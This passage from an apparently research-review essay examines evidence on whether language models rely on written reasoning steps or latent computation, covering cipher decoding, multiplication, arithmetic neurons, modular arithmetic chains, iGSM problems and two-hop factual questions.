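| 13, most probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13, least probable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers for the most probable words at shift 13, and 55 of them came after at least one wrong letter in its written steps. It probably guessed many of these. If its steps spell "marinor", "mariner" is an obvious correction. Ordinary words therefore make the task easier than it looks, because a model that decodes most of the letters can fill in the rest.

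The same tendency produces errors when the answer is not a word. In an example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct result is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o wrote a correct chain of reasoning and then answered "ranker zlmqwe".

At shift 13, GPT-4 got 19 nonsense strings right after writing wrong letters, compared with only one at shift 4. Plausibility can't explain these correct answers, because the strings were nonsense. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for rot-13 the model could also go directly from the encoded text to the answer when its written letters were wrong. If so, GPT-4 needed its written steps less at shift 13 than at other shifts, and testing only that familiar shift would underestimate how much it needed them in general.

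These counts also allow a rough check on whether familiarity made the written letters more accurate. Suppose each move succeeds independently with the same probability r. A seven-letter word that takes m moves per letter is then correct with probability r^(7m). At shift 4, GPT-4 wrote all the letters correctly for 47 of 200 words, or 23.5%. With the same r, it would get 0.235^(13/4), or about 1%, of words right at shift 13, but it got 16% right. Either familiarity or the fact that direction errors are harmless at shift 13 must have helped with the individual letters too.

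The two shifts in the table may not be typical. In three of the table's four rows, the final answers were more accurate than the letters, but Prabhakar and colleagues report that the final answers were generally less accurate across all shifts.

### Replacing the letters with asterisks

Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 gained from the letters it wrote or only from writing more tokens. They had it go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version they also asked it to think of the correct letter without writing it down. Accuracy in both versions was about as low as with no steps.

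This is good evidence that GPT-4 needed the content of its steps, and it agrees with the 2023 control that replaced the chain of thought with periods. The evidence is a little weaker than it seems because the instruction to hide each letter is odd and may have distracted the model. Some of the answers were words such as "encryption" and "Instagram", apparently suggested by the talk of ciphers and secrecy. *Embers of Autoregression* had similarly found that, with ordinary prompts, very wrong answers at rarer shifts were often familiar sayings or quotations.

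GPT-4 did about as well when the solved example contained mistakes, either random decoded letters or a shift of 14 when the prompt described a shift of 13. The model seems to have copied the example's layout and supplied the procedure itself. Corrupting the example is therefore a poor test of whether a model uses its own written steps.

### Multiplication at sizes left out of training

Researchers can only estimate how often a given shift appears in GPT-4's training data. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) had more control in *Faith and Fate*, because they trained a model on multiplication problems up to a chosen size and tested it on larger ones. They represent each problem as a computation graph, with a node for every value and an arrow from each value to those computed from it.

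For 7 × 49, the starting nodes are the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the solver writes down 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives the answer, 343. The depth of the graph is the length of its longest path, which here runs through the carried 6. Its width reflects how many values the solver must track at once. A written solution, or scratchpad, lists each node after the nodes it depends on.

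Without special training, GPT-4 solved 59% of multiplication problems with two three-digit numbers, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers approached five digits. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 in two ways and held back a tenth of the problems at the trained sizes for testing.

| Training format | Largest sizes in training | New problems of trained sizes | Larger problems |
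|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer (about 1.8 million problems) | 3 by 3 digits, 4 by 2 digits | near perfect | sharp drop |
| Question and scratchpad | 3 by 2 digits | near perfect | almost complete failure |

Training for much longer, in two runs that cost $50,000 and $40,000, did not help. Dziri and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned the component operations in a general way, even when it trained on every step. They estimate that covering all sizes up to 5 by 5 digits with scratchpads would have cost about $700 million, which made it infeasible.

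They also give a mathematical argument for why models fail on large problems. If each of n steps fails with probability ε, and the model rarely recovers from a mistake, its chance of a correct answer is about (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. But a constant error rate per step doesn't explain such an abrupt fall in accuracy on problems larger than those in training. Suppose a model gets 98% of 3-by-2 problems right. These contain six one-digit multiplications, and 4-by-3 problems contain twelve. If the total number of steps grows in proportion, the same error rate would leave accuracy at 0.98², or about 96%.

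### Did success depend on familiar subproblems?

Dziri and colleagues propose that the model matched parts of each new problem to calculations it had seen in training. For each value in a solution, they counted how often the subproblem leading to it occurred in the training data. Subproblems from test problems the model solved correctly occurred much more often than those from problems it got wrong.

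That correlation may be partly an effect of how they measured it. They take the subproblems from the solution the model wrote, and the training solutions contain no errors, so a subproblem in which 7 × 9 comes to 64 can't match anything in training. Wrong solutions would appear less familiar even if the model followed a general procedure and made random errors. Taking the subproblems from the correct solution instead would avoid this.

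Another finding resembles the rot-13 results. The scratchpad model had not trained on 4-by-2 problems, yet it solved some of them, and 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's original training data included many products and that the model recalled the answers. There are 810,000 such problems, so the data can't have included them all. The count treats any value missing from the reference solution as an error, so it would include steps from a valid but different method. Still, a model that often gets the right product after wrong steps is not relying fully on those steps.

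Some digits of a product are easy to predict without the full calculation. To find them, Dziri and colleagues computed the relative information gain, (H(Y) − H(Y|X))/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about an output digit Y and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty left once the input digits X are known. A value of 1 means the input digits determine the output digit. The results for multiplying two five-digit numbers are as follows.

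| Digit of the product | Input digits used | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | both last digits | 1.00 |
| First | both first digits | 0.79 |
| Next to last | both last digits | 0.10 |
| Second | both first digits | 0.09 |

The models often got the outer digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. Giving credit for each correct digit would therefore overstate how well they multiplied. Requiring the whole product to be correct mostly avoids this, because the middle digits depend on nearly all the input.

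### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Accuracy alone does not show how a network reaches an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons of four models, including Llama 3 8B, as they completed short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without written steps. They altered the activity of one neuron at a time and measured how much this changed the probability of the correct answer. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, roughly 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the models' correct answers.

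Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Others respond when a particular operand is even or falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, the neuron for results between 150 and 180 narrows the answer to about 30 candidates. A neuron that favored results ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and neurons for other patterns could then single out 158. No single neuron does the subtraction or needs to store this particular problem.

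To check that the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on prompts that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and by less on other prompts. Switching off several types relevant to the same prompt lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, which has published versions saved throughout training, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined.

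The result makes it harder to classify a model as either memorizing answers or following a procedure. A model with many overlapping patterns can answer problems it has never seen, so fresh instances won't reveal that it relies on them. Testing larger numbers can reveal this, because a pattern for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with results in the millions. The result also shows that a model can answer short sums correctly and immediately without silently carrying out the steps a person would write down.

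These findings come from models that represent any number up to a certain limit (1,000 in Llama 3 8B) as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads digits separately might do something closer to written arithmetic. They also defined the patterns themselves after looking at the neurons, and may have missed others that are harder for people to recognize.

### Changing the task, length and format

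GPT-3 had also trained on large amounts of unknown text before it was trained on multiplication. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed this uncertainty by training small networks from scratch on strings of letters. Their two main operations are a letter shift of 13 and a rotation that moves the first letter to the end, so that "APPLE" becomes "PPLEA". The network applies one or more operations in order and writes the intermediate strings.

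A network got every answer right on the combinations of operations it had trained on. Accuracy on new combinations was practically zero, even when the network had trained on both operations in other combinations. In one test, the training data contained every ordered pair of operations except two rotations in a row. The network wrote the intermediate string correctly and then gave a wrong answer in almost every case. It failed to combine known operations, but the training data made this more likely. A rotation always appeared together with a letter shift, so a network could learn the two as a fixed pair. Learning fixed pairs would work less well with dozens of operations instead of two.

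Networks trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters to match the training length. Networks trained only on problems with a fixed number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Small changes to the prompt also reduced accuracy, especially inserting a meaningless token. Changing the strings and operations reduced it more than changing the rest of the text.

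Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and they support this with a theorem that limits test error to the training error plus 2BΔ and a small sampling term. B is the largest possible loss on a single problem, and Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test problems have a length that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem therefore allows complete failure on held-out lengths but doesn't predict it.

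Networks trained only on strings of letters may not represent large models trained on much of the web. Zhao and colleagues found the same patterns in networks from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on their data. These results reasonably address the concern about size, at least up to 14 billion parameters. They are less convincing about breadth of training, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of problems can itself make a general model respond as if every problem came from that set. Zhao and colleagues also found that the networks quickly learned an unseen combination once it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A large model's training data may well include a few examples of most simple operations.

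### Other causes of failure outside the range

Changing a cipher's shift from 13 to 12 leaves the prompt, the written steps and the answer the same length, whereas adding digits to a multiplication problem makes all three longer. Accuracy can therefore fall on longer problems for several reasons besides the lack of a general procedure.

A transformer receives a position encoding, which marks where each token is in the text. A network trained only on short problems has had no practice with later positions, so it may fail to line up the digits even if it can multiply them. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks generalized well on arithmetic only when the position encoding reflected the structure of the task. The way a model splits numbers into tokens could cause similar trouble. Dziri and colleagues tested this by training a GPT-2 model from scratch, with one token per digit,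 on problems up to 4 by 4 digits, and it still failed on 3-by-3 problems. Those were within its training range, so the model had not learned the task at all, and the experiment is little help in explaining why GPT-3 failed on larger sizes.

Output limits affected the cipher experiments, as they had the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-4 could write at most 200 tokens. It made few errors on the number sequences, and most of those were unfinished solutions.

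The layout of the steps may matter even more. Dziri and colleagues' sample scratchpad labels the partial products A and B and then adds them. If the second number never has more than two digits in training, as the trained sizes suggest, training includes no third partial product. A model that had learned to multiply digits and add A and B would still fail on a 3-by-3 problem. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) explains in theoretical terms why this matters. Written steps can extend a model's range because the model applies the same step repeatedly, so each step can be familiar even when the whole problem is new. That advantage disappears if the longer problem requires a kind of step absent from training.

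Reading the model's steps helps to separate these causes. Dziri and colleagues found that values early in the calculation were almost all correct, and that later errors came more often from an earlier wrong value than from a new miscalculation. This suggests the models could do most single steps but not a long series of them. Counting the solutions that omit a partial product or copy a digit into the wrong column would also be useful.

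A model's choice of output format can hide what it has learned. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small networks trained on multiplication problems, some with worked steps and the rest with only the answer. When just 10% or 25% of the examples had steps, accuracy was close to zero if the network always chose the most likely next token. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%. In some runs, even before reinforcement learning, accuracy under random sampling was about equal to the share of examples with steps. That would happen if a network could solve the problems whenever it wrote out the steps, but usually answered directly. The experiment did not test larger sizes, but it shows that a network can have near-zero accuracy even when it has learned a procedure that works.

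*Strategy-Induct* (2026) had language models write better instructions for a task, and found that these raised accuracy more on uncommon shifts than on common ones, although GPT-4o got worse at shift 10. The instructions may have helped by explaining how to continue past the end of the alphabet. Some of the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar shifts may therefore disappear with a clearer prompt.

### Results from reasoning models

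Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier and were not trained specifically to reason at length. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the cipher test with o1-preview. Its accuracy was 47% for the least probable answers and 92% for the most probable. It did about equally well at shifts 12 and 13 when the answers were probable, but better at 13 when they were less probable, even though a shift of 12 takes one fewer move per letter. It also used far more reasoning tokens at 12. Training for reasoning had reduced the effect of familiarity but not removed it, at least in this model, which is now two years old.

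*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested models on multiplication at different reasoning settings, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits matched. The table gives accuracy in percent. The lowest setting is "minimal" for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and no reasoning for the other two models.

| Model | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
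|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 42.2 |

GPT-5's 97.8% accuracy is strong evidence that language models can multiply reliably in writing, although the GPT-3 results once seemed to suggest otherwise. GPT-5 was the least accurate of the four at the lowest setting, so its advantage came from the reasoning. These accuracies are averages over the whole test, so they don't show how large the numbers must be before a model needs written steps.

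Larger models also seem to depend less on having seen a particular product. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) examined multiplication in the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. The small models did clearly better on problems that occur in a text corpus. Larger models had more trouble with carrying, and more of their errors had the correct last digit or missed the answer by a multiple of ten. The paper interprets these errors as signs of something like long multiplication. A correct last digit is weak evidence for that, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers and a model could get it from a simple pattern. Difficulty with carrying is stronger evidence, because carrying would not make a stored product harder to recall.

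The point at which models need written steps has moved since 2023, when GPT-4 solved 59% of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models now get more than 90% of these problems right without reasoning, so they no longer work as an example of a task that requires it in writing. Frontier models still can't multiply five-digit numbers unless they write out steps, and there are 8.1 billion pairs of such numbers, so a model is unlikely to have stored the answer to a random problem. Longer chains of modular arithmetic can also add steps without using larger numbers.

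## Chained arithmetic without written steps

A chain of small sums can have more steps without having larger numbers. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained networks to answer such chains without written steps and traced many of their mistakes to one shortcut. A typical problem gives a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b, and asks for c. Every step after the first combines the previous result with a new number.

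The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22. For example, 20 + 5 gives 2, and 3 − 8 gives 18. Every number then fits in a single token, and the network has only a small table of sums to learn, so if it fails, the individual sums are unlikely to be the reason.

### Counting the possible chains

The first step has 23 × 23 pairs of numbers and two operators, or 1,058 possibilities. Each later step has 23 numbers, two operators and two positions for the variable (before or after the operator), or 92 possibilities. That makes 1,058 × 92⁴, or about 76 billion, different five-step chains. Lin and colleagues trained on 25,000 chains of each length from two to five steps, plus every possible one-step problem. The training set contains only about one in three million of the five-step chains, so a network could have stored the answers to only a negligible share of them.

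The network could memorize short chains more easily. There are only 97,336 two-step chains, and the training set gives the answers to a quarter of them. Without a further control, about a quarter of the longer test problems would begin with two steps whose result the network might have memorized, leaving only the rest to work out. Lin and colleagues therefore removed every test chain whose first two or more steps also appear in training. The filter ignores variable names but apparently not the order of the numbers, so a test chain that starts with 2 + 1 could pass even if training has the same chain starting with 1 + 2.

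The researchers replaced the variables with random letters so that alphabetical order wouldn't reveal the order of the steps. When each training chain appeared with only one set of letters, the network had trouble with the same chain in other letters. Two sets per chain were enough to fix this. A researcher who had used only one set might have concluded that the network had trouble with the arithmetic.

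The 76 billion chains differ mostly in their numbers. If we ignore the numbers, a five-step chain has only 2 × 4⁴ = 512 patterns of operators and positions, and each pattern appears about 49 times among the 25,000 training chains. The test therefore measures whether a network can handle new numbers in familiar patterns. Only the held-out chains of six and seven steps have new patterns.

### Steps in order

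The network was a 12-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), trained from scratch. When every problem listed its steps in order, it could answer without writing anything first, with 100% accuracy on new chains of up to five steps, 99% on six steps and nearly 90% on seven.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the network does chained arithmetic without written steps. They ran the network on a problem and on a slightly altered copy, then reran the original with a small block of the network's internal activations replaced by those from the altered copy. If this lowers the network's score for the correct answer, the block carries information that the answer depends on. The important blocks were at the end of each step, and they were in deeper layers for later steps.

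This test shows where information travels but doesn't identify the information. In a second test, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two steps, either keeping the result of the second step the same or changing it. For example, if a chain begins a = 4 + 6 and d = a + 5, d is 15. Changing the steps to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 10 keeps d at 15, while changing them to a = 4 + 1 and d = a + 4 makes it 9. The effect of patching faded from the third step on when d stayed the same, but remained strong when d changed. The later part of the network therefore seems to use the value of d rather than the numbers that produced it.

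Restricting how far back the network could attend gave a similar result. Each step is six tokens long. When each token could attend only to itself and the five before it, the network failed completely, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the range included the previous step's result. Together, these tests are good evidence of latent reasoning, at least on chains in this fixed format.

### Subtracted variables in shuffled chains

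Lin and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on chains whose steps came in random order. Its accuracy fell to about 40% at five steps, and most errors occurred when a step subtracted the variable from a number, as in b = 3 − a.

Their explanation is that the network combines the numbers without working out the intermediate results. This works when a step adds the variable or subtracts a number from it, because the order of the terms makes no difference. It fails when the variable comes after the minus sign, because that reverses the sign of everything calculated so far.

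| | With b = a − 3 | With b = 3 − a |
|---|---|---|
| First step, a = 6 + 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Second step | 8 − 3 = 5 | 3 − 8 = −5, or 18 modulo 23 |
| Third step, c = 4 + b | 9 | 22 |
| Joining the numbers, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 | 9 (right) | 9 (wrong) |

The next table gives the network's accuracy in percent by the number of subtracted variables. The ranges cover test problems with steps in forward, reversed and random order.

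| Subtracted variables | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 90–92 |
| 1 | 73–83 | 15–33 | 9–20 |
| 2 | 15–35 | 8 | 3–4 |
| 3 | – | 8–12 | 2–5 |
| 4 | – | – | 2–3 |

On five-step chains with two or more subtracted variables, the network did about as well as random guessing, which is right 4% of the time. The order of the steps in the test made much less difference, as the explanation predicts, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

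A network that used only the shortcut would get about 35% of five-step chains right. In the generator, a quarter of the steps after the first subtract the variable, so the probability that a five-step chain has no such step is 0.75⁴, or 32%. The shortcut is always right on those chains. On the others, it is right only by coincidence, about one time in 23. The guessing baseline for five-step chains is therefore about 35%, far above the 4% expected from picking a possible answer at random.

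| Steps | Expected accuracy of the shortcut alone | Accuracy of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 81–87% |
| 4 | 45% | 51–57% |
| 5 | 35% | 37–43% |
| 6 | 27% | 19–23% |

Just adding up the numbers would score almost 40% on five-step chains, so the network's score of 40% is little evidence of latent reasoning. On two-step and three-step chains, the network does much better than this shortcut would, so it must handle some subtracted variables properly. "Reasoning through shortcuts" is too strong a description of those cases.

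Patching supports the same mixed conclusion. Lin and colleagues applied it to a larger pretrained network because the smaller one was so inaccurate. When a step added the variable or subtracted a number from it, only the activations at the numbers and at the final answer mattered, as expected if the network were combining the numbers directly. When a step subtracted the variable, the activations at the variable mattered too, so the network apparently used the variable's value there, though often unsuccessfully.

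### Do more examples remove the problem?

Chains with many subtracted variables are rare in training. Only about 100 of the 25,000 five-step chains (0.4%) have four. Rarity can't explain the first drop in accuracy, because chains with exactly one subtracted variable are the most common kind, at 42%. It can't fully explain the other drops either, because the network trained on ordered steps had the same mix of operations in its training data, and its accuracy on seven-step problems hardly changed with the number of subtracted variables.

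Rarity seems to matter once a network has enough capacity and training. The table gives percent accuracy on shuffled five-step problems, by number of subtracted variables. The 24-layer network started from GPT-2's published weights.

| Network and number of five-step training chains | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, from scratch, 25,000 | 90 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 layers, pretrained, 25,000 | 100 | 90 | 83 | 35 | 8 |
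| 24 layers, pretrained, 50,000 | 100 | 97 | 92 | 70 | 26 |
| 24 layers, pretrained, 500,000 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 81 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100 | 89 | 81 | 74 | 61 |

Lin and colleagues read these results as confirmation. They say that more data helps slightly within the trained lengths but doesn't fix the core flaw, because the networks still do poorly when almost every variable is subtracted. But a network that gets 95% of problems with two subtracted variables right can't be relying on the simple shortcut, and its accuracy on the rarest kind of problem rose from 8% to 44% as the training data grew. The original result seems better described as the failure of a small network with little training than as a limit on what such networks can do without writing.

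Without pretraining, doubling the number of layers from 12 to 24 did not change accuracy. Among pretrained GPT-2 models, those larger than the medium size were no more accurate than the medium model.

### GPT-4o and other models from 2024

Lin and colleagues also tested four large models from 2024, which had not been trained on problems from this generator. The test used three-step problems because even GPT-4o got less than 35% of four-step problems right when one variable was subtracted. The researchers told the models to answer directly and discarded any response that included written steps.

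GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B also declined. The decline also appeared when the researchers replaced the algebraic notation with word problems about people who own apples. GPT-4o scored 94% on these with no subtracted variables, 47% with one and 28% with two. Claude scored 98%, 79% and 35%, but only 5% on problems with two subtracted variables when the steps were in reverse order.

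A different weakness with subtraction could have produced a similar decline. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that models which add almost perfectly often leave out the minus sign when a result is negative. Lin and colleagues limited this problem by keeping intermediate results between 0 and 22, so the models also didn't need to calculate modulo 23. Familiarity is harder to rule out, because expressions such as "a − 12" may be more common in training data than "12 − a". A model could then be worse at the second form even if it worked through the steps one at a time. Single-step problems of both forms would help test this.

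GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two subtracted variables. The nine-step problems amount to adding ten signed numbers, which a model can do without finding any of the intermediate results, so success on them is not evidence of nine steps of latent reasoning. The number of steps in a problem is therefore a poor guide to how much serial computation it requires, and a generator that produced only problems without subtracted variables would greatly overstate what a model can do without writing.

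### Reasoning or a fixed pattern?

The network trained on ordered steps avoided the shortcut, but its task was easier in one respect. Lin and colleagues point out that it never had to keep track of variables, because the variable in each step always stood for the result of the previous step. The network could ignore the letters and apply each operation to the latest result.

The network exploits a fixed pattern in the order of the steps, but it also seems to compute intermediate results. Whether that counts as reasoning depends on whether reasoning has to include finding the right variable. A further test could keep the steps in order but have some of them use a result from before the previous step, such as a fourth step that uses the result of the second. This would show whether the network reads the variables' letters at all.

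High accuracy with subtracted variables doesn't prove that a network works step by step, because a more elaborate shortcut always gives the right answer. It reverses a number's sign if later steps contain an odd number of subtracted variables. In the example with b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 each change sign once, and −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 gives −1, which is 22 modulo 23. A network could compute all the signs at once and then add up the numbers, without finding b. The main evidence that the ordered-step network didn't use this shortcut is the patching test, in which the effect faded when the second result stayed the same.

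The network passes each result to a deeper layer for the next step, so without written steps, a long enough chain should use up all twelve layers. Accuracy fell from 99% at six steps to nearly 90% at seven, which may be an early sign of this limit, although the unfamiliar length could also be the cause.

### Grade-school problems with written solutions

The arithmetic modulo 23 comes from earlier work that reached a much more favorable conclusion. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2 network of the same depth to write out solutions to grade-school word problems generated by iGSM. The problems describe quantities such as the number of backpacks in each film studio of a school. Some quantities depend directly on others, and some require the network to know that, for example, a daypack is a kind of backpack. The generator shuffles the sentences and includes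 quantities the solution does not need.

Ye and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of operations in the solution. They trained one network on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21, and tested both on longer ones.

| Largest number of operations in training | At that number | Longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 91.8% at 20 operations, 76.8% at 23 |
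| 21 | 99.4% | 94.4% at 28 operations, 82.8% at 32 |

A program checked every calculation and dependency in the written solution, so a correct final answer reached by luck didn't count. The test problems with more steps had about as many tokens as the training problems. This avoids a difficulty in testing multiplication on held-out sizes, where larger problems are also longer texts.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the network learned skills instead of memorizing templates, which they define as the structure of a solution with all numbers and names removed. They estimate that there are at least 7 billion templates with 15 operations and 90 trillion with 21, compared with the 512 patterns in a five-step chain. They also used a hash function, which turns any text into a seemingly random number, to assign each template a value from 0 to 22, then trained on templates with values below 17 and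 tested on the rest. As a result, no test problem shared its structure with a training problem, which is a stricter separation than the filter on shared calculations provides.

The first network's accuracy also barely changed when Ye and colleagues changed the sampling distribution. They generated problems with 20 operations and then asked about a different, randomly chosen quantity, which alters the mix of problems considerably. The network scored 91.6% on these, though the new question could require fewer operations.

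This is strong evidence against recall of templates, and it makes simple shortcuts unlikely, because every step of the written solution had to be right. Guessing would be more of a concern if only the answer were graded. Any quantity of a type that the problem doesn't mention is zero by default, and multiplying by zero gives zero, so 0 is a common answer. In an easier version of iGSM that uses arithmetic modulo 5, always answering 0 is right about 32% of the time, compared with 20% if all five answers were equally common. GPT-4 Turbo, which could write out its steps, scored between 27% and 47% on problems with 11 or more operations, so it may have been doing little better than guessing. These scores are imprecise because there were only 30 problems at each size, and they don't show how current models would perform.

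Other researchers have reused the iGSM generator because it keeps the full calculation behind each problem. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses iGSM to check models' written steps automatically. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters on data that included iGSM problems with up to 10 operations. The model solved an 11-operation problem with no unnecessary steps, but its accuracy dropped quickly as problems became more complex.

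The two sets of results are compatible, since Lin's networks answered immediately and Ye's wrote out every operation. The studies also used different problems and different amounts of training data, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to writing alone. To measure the gain from writing, a researcher would have to train the same network on the same iGSM problems with and without the written solutions.

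Even the network that wrote its solutions did part of the work without writing it down. Suppose a problem states that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. The shortest solution never computes E. On problems from the original sampler, Ye and colleagues' networks averaged at most 0.01 unnecessary operations per correct solution. They wrote no plan, so they must have worked out which quantities they needed before writing them. When the researchers changed the question, unnecessary operations rose to as many as about 0.7 per solution on the longest problems, so this unwritten planning was less reliable outside the training distribution.

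The networks also needed enough layers to plan well. A 16-layer network solved longer problems than a 4-layer network with twice as many parameters, even though both wrote out their steps. The written solution therefore contains the arithmetic but not the search for which arithmetic to do. This means a task can require written steps even when some of the reasoning is unwritten.

### Newer models and longer training

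Nobody seems to have published the subtracted-variable test for models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, where GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of generated problems with five to seven nested operations without written steps, while GPT-5.2 solved 23.2%. If the generator often subtracts a computed value from a number, GPT-5.5 can't have a serious weakness of the kind GPT-4o showed. Comparing accuracy on problems with different numbers of such subtractions would settle this, and might also explain part of GPT-5.2's low score.

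Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, studied the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, as it answered two-step problems without writing out the steps. The first step adds or subtracts two digits to give b, and the second computes k + b or k − b. For pairs of problems, Merin replaced the model's entire internal state on one problem with its state on the other at the five positions between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. If the model had computed b and carried it forward, the answer should have changed to match the other problem's b. That happened in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, although the same kind of replacement at one of the original numbers changed the answer in 88% to 90%.

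Qwen2.5-7B, unlike the network trained on ordered chains, does not appear to carry the intermediate result b from one step to the next. It may combine all the numbers at the end, as the shortcut would, or find b only when it answers. The model answered these problems correctly, which makes the result more informative than a failure would be. Merin does not rule out that the model carries b forward weakly in combination with k.

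Different training might change this, as it did for proofs in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026). The models had to name the next step of a proof immediately, using rules about invented categories. A problem is harder when a model must search more steps ahead to tell the right branch from a wrong one. The researchers started with short searches and lengthened them whenever the model reached 98% accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025, eventually reached 98% on problems requiring searches of up to 256 steps. When trained with the same amount of computation but on the full range of difficulty from the start, it stayed at about 45%.

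A 256-step search has far more steps than the model has layers, so the model can't be following one link per layer. It might combine many links at once or use some regularity in the generator, which also produced the test problems. Training on these proofs improved results on 11 other reasoning benchmarks, which makes a purely generator-specific trick less likely. Progress slowed during training, and the fitted curves suggest a maximum search length for each model, from 51 steps for one with 410 million parameters to 235 for one with 2.8 billion. Below that maximum, low no-CoT accuracy may reflect the order of the model's training problems, and the same network could later learn to answer without written steps.

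## Two-hop questions about real and invented facts

The prompts for the arithmetic chains contained every number, so the networks had little to recall beyond a table of sums. A two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?", tests whether a model can combine remembered facts without writing out the steps. The model needs one fact to get from the song to John Lennon and a second to get from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the question describes but doesn't name.

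Models often know both facts that a two-hop question requires and still answer wrongly when they have to reply immediately. Researchers call the share of such failures the compositionality gap. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025) argue that the gap matters for overseeing AI systems because combining two facts is such a basic skill. If models couldn't do it without writing, many complicated tasks would probably require written reasoning too.

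### Two ways to skip the bridge

A model can answer "Yoko Ono" without using Lennon as an intermediate step, because many texts about the song mention her. Training on those texts can teach the model to link the song directly to her.

A model can also answer that kind of question by guessing a frequent answer. Suppose it has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. But a model could also guess the United States because Johansson is American, or because the country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model found the year. The singer Adele was born in 1988, so for her the answer is South Korea, which neither shortcut would produce.

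For two-hop questions, researchers can either keep real facts and filter out the questions a model can answer through shortcuts, or invent facts and teach them to the model. Renaming the entities doesn't help, because a model has no stored facts about a person with a new name.

### Filtering real facts

SOCRATES, a dataset from 2024, contains 7,232 real-fact questions that passed several filters. The first step in building it was choosing which relations to combine. Performer and spouse are a poor pair because texts about a song often mention the performer's family. Birth year and Olympics host work better, since few writers have a reason to connect a singer with the host of the Olympics in the year she was born.

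They then searched a collection of 4.8 billion documents, as a proxy for the models' unpublished training data, and removed every question whose first entity and answer appear together in a document. This filter can remove questions unnecessarily, since some web page surely mentions both Adele and South Korea without connecting them through 1988. It can also keep questions it should remove, because a model may have trained on documents outside the collection, or on pages that spell a name differently.

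The co-occurrence filter doesn't remove questions that a model can get right by guessing a frequent answer. To catch those, the researchers gave models only part of each question and removed the questions that models could still answer. A model that names the right Olympic host when the prompt mentions no person doesn't need the first fact. Balepur and colleagues similarly hid the question and showed models only the answer options.

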